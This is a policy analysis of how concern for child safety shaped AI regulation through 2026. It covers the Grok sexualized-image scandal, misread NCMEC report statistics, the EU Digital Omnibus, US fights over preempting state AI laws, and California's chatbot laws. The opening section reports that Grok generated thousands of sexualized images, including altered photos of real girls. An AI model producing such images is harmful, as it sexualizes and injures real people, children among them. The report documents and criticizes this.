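The estimate depends more on the definition used than on chance. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and didn't check whether Grok had altered a real photograph or invented a person. Bouchaud used a different sample of 20,000 images, most of them from before the surge, checked by hand those that seemed to show people aged 18 or under, and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing. Applied to 4.6 million images, that rate would give about 6,900. By either estimate, Grok made thousands of such images in less than two weeks.

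By December 2026, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, was describing the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The original figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. These caveats hardly excuse what Grok produced. In one example, a user had Grok alter a girl's before-school selfie to show her in a bikini, which harmed her whether or not a court would call the picture abuse material.

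Regulators opened investigations quickly but have been slow to finish them. Britain, France, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating within days, according to TechSpot. Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

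### What 1.5 million reports contained

American companies must tell the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Reports increased more than 20-fold between 2024 and 2025, but these totals alone do not show that the number of AI-made abuse images grew as much.

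Most of the increase came from Amazon reporting matches to known images, not new ones. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, revealed that Amazon scanned the data it gathered to train its models. Its software compared each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with those of known abuse images of real children. Amazon removed the matches before training and reported them. It said none of the material was AI-generated, and that it had set the software to accept loose matches, which produced "a high percentage of false positives."

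NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later broke down the total. The figures are rounded down, so they add up to slightly less than 1.5 million.

| Type of report in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material in other training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate them with an uploaded image and a written prompt | 30,000 |
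| Users running an existing abuse file through an AI tool without a prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| Use of AI unclear | 133,000 |

About three-quarters of the reports came from scans of training data, and about half of 1 percent clearly concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* adds together the three rows about users and describes 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such images. That description fits 37,000 of them. The other 145,000 are harder to interpret, because NCMEC elsewhere says that these users "engage or alter" a file, which might mean only that someone uploaded it.

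### How the total spread

In July 2025, the *New York Times* published a count of 485,000 reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline saying that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. A correction the next day explained that the total included attempts to create such material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still missed the main problem, which was that most of the reports concerned neither AI-generated images nor attempts to create them.

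In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) put the half-year total at 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier, with no breakdown. A senior official said the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm." In October, the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* said that NCMEC had received nearly half a million reports of AI-generated material. The bill aimed to clean training data, so Amazon's scans supported it better than a flood of new images, which is what people thought the number described, would have.

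Coffren (2025), who runs NCMEC's division for exploited children, gave a Senate committee the same half-year total that December in *Testimony of Lauren Coffren* and called it a 6,343 percent increase. That is correct relative to the first half of 2024, but she stated it right after the total for all of 2024, and the increase over that total was about 560 percent. She did say that part of the rise came from new screening by a few AI companies. But a footnote treated the screening results as a sign of how many offenders use AI. A match in Amazon's training data shows that somebody once put an abuse image where Amazon's data came from, but it doesn't show whether that person ever used AI.

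In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78 percent of the 485,000 reports involved no AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn had known that the number was ambiguous because companies used a single "Generative AI" checkbox for very different things. In 1995, critics corrected Marty Rimm's figure in about two weeks because he had published his counts. Correcting the 485,000 figure took six months because Amazon had put almost no detail in its reports. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only a week before Bloomberg's story.

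Many broader AI safety proposals also rely on companies reporting incidents to a central body. If the reporting form doesn't distinguish reports made as a precaution from reports of actual harm, the company that searches hardest for problems will seem the most dangerous, and its competitors will have a reason not to search.

### Signs of undercounting

Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated images were "very low-volume." That conclusion was reasonable in January 2026, but NCMEC's later figures complicate it. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000 that way. The checkbox companies used therefore overstated the number of reports about new images, yet most of the new images were left unmarked. NCMEC has also identified more than 275 victims, and in many cases the offender was someone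 the child knew.

The Internet Watch Foundation counts AI videos that it has found, so Amazon's scans don't affect its figures. It recorded a 26,385 percent increase in 2025, according to hejnu.ug, from 13 videos to 3,443. The growth is real and alarming, since more than half of the videos fall into the category for the most extreme abuse, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. But almost any increase from a base of 13 looks enormous as a percentage, and the foundation dealt with more than 300,000 reports containing abuse material of all kinds that year.

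Judging by these counts, AI-made abuse images seem to be increasing fast from a low level and are still a small share of all abuse material. Companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million files of suspected exploitation in 2025, about 400 times the number its staff had labeled as AI-generated in three years.

### What investigators had less time for

The images do take time from other child protection work. Coffren told senators that NCMEC and the police now have to spend time working out whether the child in a picture is real and needs rescuing. Amazon's reports contributed nothing to that work. Fallon McNulty, who runs the tipline, said her team had told Amazon that the reports were "inactionable." Neither NCMEC nor the police have published how many hours this work takes.

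An exclusive focus on AI would miss harms such as financial sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish a teenager's nude pictures unless the teenager pays. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after such threats. In the first half of 2025 it received 23,593 reports of this crime, and members of the public mentioned AI in 75 of them. AI was probably involved in more, because a victim may not know how a picture was made. Still, a ban on AI image tools would do little for a boy tricked into sending a real photograph.

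The correction seems to have led to a useful inquiry. Senator Charles Grassley, who had misquoted Rimm's figure in 1995, opened the inquiry into eight companies over the poor quality of their reports, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants*. NCMEC says that two of them, Amazon's AI division and xAI, improved their reports in early 2026.

### Europe's ban and Europe's delay

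The European Union is a good place to test for crowding out, because it acted on these images and postponed other AI rules in a single law. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI, puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and on AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The duties for such software were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products a year later.

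According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those dates. It postponed the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products to 2 August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate abuse images of children, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the bans apply from 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties.

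Grok cannot have caused the delay. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025, about six weeks before the images began to spread. The proposal did not include the bans, and the stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

One side could still have accepted the delay in exchange for the bans. Talks between the Parliament and the member states failed in April 2026 and succeeded on 7 May, with the August deadline approaching, and anyone who wanted the bans could have refused to support the delay without them. A negotiator's account would be good evidence of such a deal, as would drafts in which one side dropped its objections to the delay when it got the bans, but neither seems to have become public. The theory is also weaker because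 hardly any politician would oppose banning these tools, so nobody needed to offer much in return.

The bans and the delay were most likely separate matters. A law that had to pass by August was already moving when the scandal broke, and attaching a ban to it was much faster than starting a new law, which makes this the kind of policy window John Kingdon described. The idea that the bans were cover for the delay fits the publicity better than the negotiations. The announcement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* puts "simplification measures" and the ban on "nudifier" apps in the same headline, which gave politicians something popular to talk about, but it lists the postponement first, so nobody was hiding it.

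Even if the bans did make the delay easier, the EU did not postpone its rules on the less visible risks in this report. The AI Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models separately. ComplexDiscovery notes that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises those models, was still due to get its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amending law expanded that role. The delay affected people whom a biased hiring or credit program might reject without their knowing why, and their protection will come at least 16 months late. That would be a serious harm if the standards could have been ready sooner, but there is little reason to blame Grok for it.

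Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule, since the Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The objection is strong for X but weaker for small nudifying apps, which that part of the act doesn't cover. The ban also may not cover every picture that caused the outcry, because an image of someone in a bikini isn't necessarily an intimate image.

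In September 2026 the Commission proposed broader rules for children in a bill called the KIDS Act. According to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026), companies whose companion chatbots are open to minors would have to assess the risks before launch, watch for harm afterwards and avoid designs likely to make children emotionally dependent. In the same month, 20 governments and the EU adopted a call for control of frontier AI models. Officials were evidently able to work on both subjects, although a joint call takes much less work than a law, so this doesn't show that they gave both equal effort.

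### Britain's choices

Britain was moving against image tools before the Grok scandal. In February 2025 the government said it would criminalize possessing or distributing AI tools designed to produce child abuse images. In December, shortly before Grok's new feature appeared, it promised to ban nudifying apps. The scandal had a clearer effect on British policy on chatbots. The Online Safety Act was written mainly for services where users share or search for content, so it did not cover some private conversations with chatbots. In February 2026 ministers said they would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

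In September the government went further and announced legislation that would require apps used by children to block nude images, and makers of phones and operating systems to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing them. This would protect a child about to send a picture to a blackmailer, whether or not AI is involved, but it wouldn't stop an adult from altering a child's school photograph on another device.

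That month Ofcom also warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. Its amended codes recommend hash matching, the technique that Amazon used on its training data. Hash matching can stop people from reposting a picture that somebody has already reported. But a picture that Grok has just made has no hash on any list, so the first copy would get through.

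All of these measures are narrow. The Labour Party had promised a more general one, a bill on the most powerful AI models, in its 2024 election manifesto. Ministers put the bill off in 2025, and Britain still had no such law in early December 2026. They first delayed it months before anyone used Grok to undress a stranger, so the scandal can't explain why it stalled. A likelier reason is that ministers were reluctant to get ahead of the Trump administration. The scandal may have made further delay easier for them, since they could point to what they were doing for children. Showing that it did would require evidence that officials or parliamentary time had moved from the AI bill to the new measures.

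## The fight in Congress over state AI laws

The United States has no general law on frontier AI, so most of its AI rules come from the states. Since 2025 the White House and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to limit those rules through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Concern for children helped defeat the first attempt in July 2025, and the defeat left states free to regulate frontier AI as well as chatbots. A year later the White House was offering children's online safety laws in exchange for preemption.

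### How the ban fell in July 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's budget bill. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and help China. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz how hard it would be to comply with 50 sets of rules.

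A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but under the Byrd Rule everything in it has to affect federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws doesn't, so Cruz made the ban a condition for receiving federal grants. This backfired, according to Axios. The bill offered states $500 million in new money for AI, but opponents warned that a state with its own AI rules could also lose its share of a $42 billion broadband program.

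Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the loudest Republican opponent. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years. The compromise also exempted state child safety laws and laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which prohibits using AI to copy a musician's voice without consent.

Even an exempt state law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On 30 June more than 130 organizations wrote to Senate leaders that this condition would defeat the exemption. They argued that many of these laws burdened AI by design, because states had written them in response to AI, so companies could challenge nearly any of them in court. The objection was a good one, because a rule about companion chatbots applies only to AI, unlike a general law against fraud. A judge might still have found the burden proportionate to the danger, but the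 litigation could have taken years.

The groups that signed included parents of children who had died, suicide prevention charities and musicians. They also included Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, which work on the risks of frontier AI. Megan Garcia, who was suing Character.AI over her son's death, sent senators a separate letter saying that a ban would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity."

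That evening Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing an amendment to remove the ban altogether. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 shortly after four in the morning on 1 July. Cruz voted for it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, voted against it.

### How much child safety mattered

The margin makes the opposition look more solid than it was. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media and opposed the ban, also thought it might still have survived only hours before the vote. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, only four Republicans had to join them. Once Cruz had lost those four, the other Republicans had little reason to defend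 an unpopular provision.

The motives of a few Republicans therefore matter more than those of the other senators. Axios reported after the vote that Blackburn's two main motives were her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety legislation. In her essay *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), she mentions AI-generated abuse images of children, the copying of musicians' voices, and the right of states to act when Congress has not.

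Seventeen Republican governors and 37 state attorneys general spoke out against the ban on state AI laws, which threatened their authority and broadband money whether or not it exempted child safety laws. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders praised Blackburn for defending states' rights.

Child safety was probably one of several things the opponents needed to defeat the ban. To win Blackburn over, Cruz offered a shorter ban and exceptions for both children and musicians. If child safety had been the only objection, he could have met it by dropping the condition about burdens. The governors and the broadband money made the ban hard to support even for senators who were satisfied with the exemption.

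The compromise had no exemption for laws on frontier AI, so the Senate's removal of the whole ban also left room for the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. This benefit may be smaller than it looks, since the ban applied only to states that took the money, and the coalition itself expected states with large budgets to refuse it. California could easily have given up its share of $500 million, though giving up its broadband money would have been much harder.

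Blackburn's reversal hurt the prospects of her own bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The bill would give online platforms a "duty of care," requiring them to take reasonable steps to reduce harm to children from features such as endless scroll. The Senate had passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but Blackburn needed Cruz's goodwill to pass it again. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that backing out of the deal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for the bill.

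### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption late in 2025, this time in the annual defense bill, and failed. In an executive order signed on 11 December, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. A president can't override state laws by executive order, so he also told officials to draft a preemption law for Congress.

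The order barred this draft from overriding otherwise lawful state laws in three areas: child safety, data center infrastructure, and state governments' purchase and use of AI. Officials could add other topics to the list, which did not include laws on frontier AI.

The exemption for child safety also limited only what officials could ask Congress for. The task force could still sue over a child-safety law. Still, a state legislator who wanted to avoid a fight with the federal government now had a reason to work on chatbots for teenagers instead of, for example, audits of frontier developers. Child safety could crowd out other work in this way even if no parent or campaigner wanted it to. This incentive doesn't show that any legislator made that choice, and states did continue to pass bills on frontier AI.

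### Three proposals in June 2026

In June 2026, three packages from Washington politicians dealt with state AI laws in very different ways. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page draft published by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) sets out the terms the White House was discussing with Blackburn and other senators. At the end of the month, the House passed its own package on children, the KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the European bill of the same name. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) summarizes the House package.

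| Proposal | State AI laws | Children | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Three-year preemption of laws on developing models | States keep their laws on how people use AI | Public safety plans, audits, fines of up to $1 million a day |
| White House offer | Three-year preemption | KOSA and age verification | No new duties in the reported terms |
| House KIDS Act | No preemption of AI laws | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI; age checks for pornography | Nothing |

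The White House offer also included the NO FAKES Act, a bill against AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the ban a year earlier, was now negotiating preemption in return for laws on children and artists. This may have been consistent with her earlier position. She had objected to a ban that offered nothing in return, and her 2025 essay said that states should be free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as KOSA.

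Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reports that the offer met resistance. Children's groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how many laws to override. Free speech groups also objected. The House and Senate were far apart on KOSA as well, because the House version had no duty of care.

For people worried about less visible risks, this was a poor trade. States could lose power over frontier AI, and in return Congress would pass rules mainly about social media, impersonation and age checks. The damage would have depended on details the negotiators had not settled, since a narrow preemption clause might have spared state frontier laws. Preemption might also have lasted longer than three years. The coalition of 2025 had warned that temporary federal bans tend to become permanent. In 1998, for example, Congress banned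 taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban until it made it permanent in 2016.

The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, 11 more than the two-thirds majority required under a fast procedure. Supporters described the bill as a minimum that states could exceed, but a coalition of 44 attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked House members to reject it because it used KOSA's name without KOSA's main duty. Even so, the vote shows that a large majority could pass a children's bill without giving up state AI laws.

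### A trade that included frontier AI

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would also restrict state AI laws, but it contained federal rules on the same subject. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They would also have to explain how they secure the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and how they handle the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

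A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The states would no longer write these rules, but their attorneys general could still enforce the federal ones.

AI safety groups objected anyway. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new dangers. His group had already bought ads in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but said states had done far more on issues such as child safety.

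Steinhauser's argument reversed the White House offer by using child safety to defend the states' power over all AI. It is less convincing against this draft than against the 2025 ban, because the draft left alone laws about the use of AI. But the boundary between use and development is unclear. A state law about how a chatbot must answer a suicidal teenager concerns use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue in court that the law regulates development.

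House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. If preemption is unavoidable, this version is much better for the less visible risks than the White House offer, since a federal standard would at least replace the states' frontier laws. Carson's objection is still reasonable because nobody knows what the rules should look like in three years, and a state can usually amend a law faster than Congress can.

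### The GUARD Act

Alarm over companion chatbots led to a stricter bill in the Senate. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal wrote the GUARD Act, which the Judiciary Committee approved unanimously in April 2026. It would bar anyone under 18 from using an AI companion, and parents could not waive the ban for their children. The bill defines a companion as a system that gives human-like answers and whose design encourages users to treat it as a friend, a therapist or some other emotional partner.

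The bill would also affect adults, because every chatbot user would need an account and would have to verify their age to get one. A chatbot would have to identify itself as a machine when a conversation begins and again every half hour. A company could owe $250,000 for each offense if it recklessly offered a chatbot that might draw minors into sexual conversations.

In *How a Bill Banning AI Companions for Kids*, a critical column in the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown (2026) argues that the bill's definition of an AI companion covers any chatbot with a friendly tone, including tutors and language partners. This is slightly overstated, because the system must also be designed for emotional interaction. But a cautious company might shut minors out rather than test the difference in court. Brown also fears that chatbots would stop answering teenagers' questions about contraception.

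The privacy objection is stronger. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and the bill would require them to first prove their age to a company that might leak the information. The digital rights group Fight for the Future thinks the requirement could extend to any website with a customer service chatbot. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, raised the privacy problem in committee and Cruz wanted revisions, but both voted for the bill. Few senators want to vote against protecting children from chatbots, just as few wanted to vote against Exon's indecency amendment in 1995.

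The GUARD Act is narrow, but it doesn't seem to have distracted its sponsors from broader bills. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal had also introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to federal testing before release. A year later, they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

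### The safety bills that stalled in September 2026

In September 2026, Congress came closer than before to a law on frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Cantwell soon raised concerns in public. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat negotiating with him, had stalled by the end of the month.

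Two senators tried a shortcut. Under unanimous consent, the Senate can pass a bill at once if no member objects.

- On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring advanced models to have a "kill switch" under the developer's control. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought the rule might reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused, saying that another study would cause more delay.
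- On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill on AI risk management and security. Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Neither failure had much to do with children. Paul's stated reason was the bill's scope, and the Cruz and Klobuchar talks stalled because the two sides could not agree. Kennedy had said in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections. Nobody involved blamed KOSA or the GUARD Act for using up the Senate's time. Neither of those bills had become law either, although one would expect at least one child safety law if the issue had crowded out frontier AI in the Senate.

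Preemption of state AI laws is a more likely link between child safety and frontier AI safety. Some Republicans and technology companies wanted preemption enough to offer concessions, which could cover children, frontier AI or both. If they had secured it by accepting the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), they would have had less reason to accept a duty of care for frontier developers as well.

### Campaign money and children

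The companies and their critics also took the dispute into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one light national standard for AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta had committed about $65 million to its own political groups by February 2026. One of these, the American Technology Excellence Project, promised to support candidates who would put parents in charge of how children use apps and AI.

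On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a pro-regulation group that Carson helped found. Some of the group's first ads supported Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. She was a natural choice for a group that opposed the ban on state AI laws, and her work on children's safety was easier to explain to voters than preemption.

Both sides could therefore use concern for children for different ends. Putting parents in charge sounds protective, and parental controls are useful, but the slogan also shifts responsibility away from the company, as Anton Leicht feared. These totals cover all of the groups' campaigning. Spending reports to the Federal Election Commission list the candidate an advertisement was for but not its theme, so we can't tell from them how much was spent on messages about children.

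### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) concludes that the result upends Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined data centers with all other AI issues, so the new majority can't tell from the answers whether to address children's safety or loss of control over AI first.

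Trump can still veto what Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that this will lead to light regulation. It could just as easily revive the trade of June 2026, since Trump wants preemption and Democrats can give it to him.

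The new Congress hasn't settled who would write an AI law. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some future committee chairs oppose the idea because they would lose influence. In mid-November, senators in the outgoing Congress hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Because Congress has to pass that bill, it is also a convenient place for a late bargain.

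### When children's safety is a shield and when it is a price

In 2025, concern about child safety protected wider state AI rules because the proposed ban's exemption for child safety laws was badly written. Children's groups could not rely on it, so they needed the whole ban to fail, as AI safety groups did. If Cruz had written a sound exemption, Blackburn might have kept to the deal, and the states' power over frontier AI would have depended on governors and broadband money.

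By June 2026 the White House had found a way to separate children's safety from other AI risks. It offered Blackburn a federal children's law, which she had wanted for years, in exchange for overriding state laws on the other risks. The trade stalled partly because many children's groups still preferred to keep the states involved, since a state can pass a chatbot law while Congress argues about the duty of care. Their refusal also protected state laws on dangers that they seldom campaign about.

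That protection lasts only as long as it serves the groups' interests. A federal bill with a strong duty of care and a clear exemption for state child-safety laws could satisfy most of them, and it might still preempt every state law on frontier AI. AI safety groups can't prevent this by asking children's advocates to turn down a good law for children. They would do better to have federal frontier rules ready to go into the same bill, as Obernolte and Trahan did, so that anyone who wants preemption has to accept both the child-safety rules and the frontier rules.

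## California's chatbot laws and frontier AI laws

While Congress argued, California acted on both companion chatbots and frontier AI in 2025 and again in 2026, so it is a good place to check whether work on one displaced work on the other. Outside audits are especially informative, because legislators tried to write them into both kinds of bill. (SB and AB stand for Senate Bill and Assembly Bill.)

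| Bill | Subject | Outcome | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Signed 29 September 2025 | Dropped from the bill |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Signed 13 October 2025 | Dropped from the bill |
| AB 1064 | Companion chatbots for children | Vetoed 13 October 2025 | Dropped from the bill |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | Signed 9 September 2026 | State registry of auditors |
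| SB 813 | Independent evaluators of AI | Signed 9 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| SB 1119 | Companion chatbots for children | Signed 10 September 2026 | Required from 2029 |

### Two laws and a veto in 2025

SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety protocols if they work with models trained on more than a set amount of computing power. Those with revenue above $500 million must disclose more. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) notes that State Senator Scott Wiener tailored the bill to win over Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed another of Wiener's bills the year before. Companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models.

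Two weeks later Newsom signed SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla. A company that offers a companion chatbot must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service, and must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. These rules protect users of all ages, and the definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include ChatGPT. Every three hours, a company also had to remind users it knew to be minors to take a break.

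On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have banned companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit exchanges with them. The Senate had already narrowed the bill significantly, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), but Newsom still thought it could amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. His reading was plausible, because a company can make harmful replies rare but can hardly prove that its model is incapable of them. Supporters could answer that a company that can't prove this shouldn't offer the chatbot to children.

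In 2025 the frontier AI bill became law and the strictest children's bill did not. One would expect the opposite if concern for children had pushed frontier AI aside.

Earlier versions of all three bills would have required independent audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The earlier version of SB 53, for example, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following their own safety protocols. In a letter about AB 1405, four business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said that it lacked standards. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could be an auditor and what standards to apply. The same obstacle existed whether a bill concerned teenagers or catastrophes.

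### From a ballot proposal to Adam's Law

California voters can pass laws directly through ballot initiatives. In early 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the group that had sponsored AB 1064, jointly proposed one on chatbots and children, covering age assurance, risk assessments, content, privacy, audits and enforcement. In March a coalition of children's advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations published a letter against letting OpenAI write its own regulations. The advocacy group Children Now found "numerous loopholes" in the proposal, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the effort on hold.

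Business groups also preferred the Legislature to a ballot initiative. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), they opposed Padilla's new bill unless it was amended, but called it an important step in the right direction. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks built on the ballot proposal's framework. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that the Senate passed the resulting bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4. Newsom signed it along with 12 other bills on children and technology, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

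The law, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, requires companies from July 2027 to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering a child excessively or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Because the standard is reasonable measures, a company can comply even if its model sometimes fails, which avoids the problem Newsom saw in AB 1064.

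By default, children get one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change the limits. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations is also off by default. For 16- and 17-year-olds, a company may turn memory on only if it has effective controls against "degradation" of its safety measures, such as limits on long conversations. This condition addresses the weakness that OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines sued.

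The bill became weaker in some ways over the summer. The June version required annual audits, with the full reports going to the attorney general. The final law requires audits every two years, starting by 2029, and also before a company releases a change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The attorney general gets a summary and can demand the full report only for cause. Legislators also removed punitive damages and a plan to let researchers study audit data. Business groups had complained about the cost of audits, but not every change was a concession to them. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that wanted the bill to protect adults too, had also suggested a two-year cycle.

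A company can avoid most of these duties by keeping children out. It must then check ages and explain publicly how it does so, but it needs no risk assessment or audit under this law. Anthropic, which limits its Claude app to adults, could use this option. A company can instead skip age checks and give everyone the children's protections. That would help adults too, but few companies are likely to choose it, because adults would face the two-hour limit until the company knew they weren't children.

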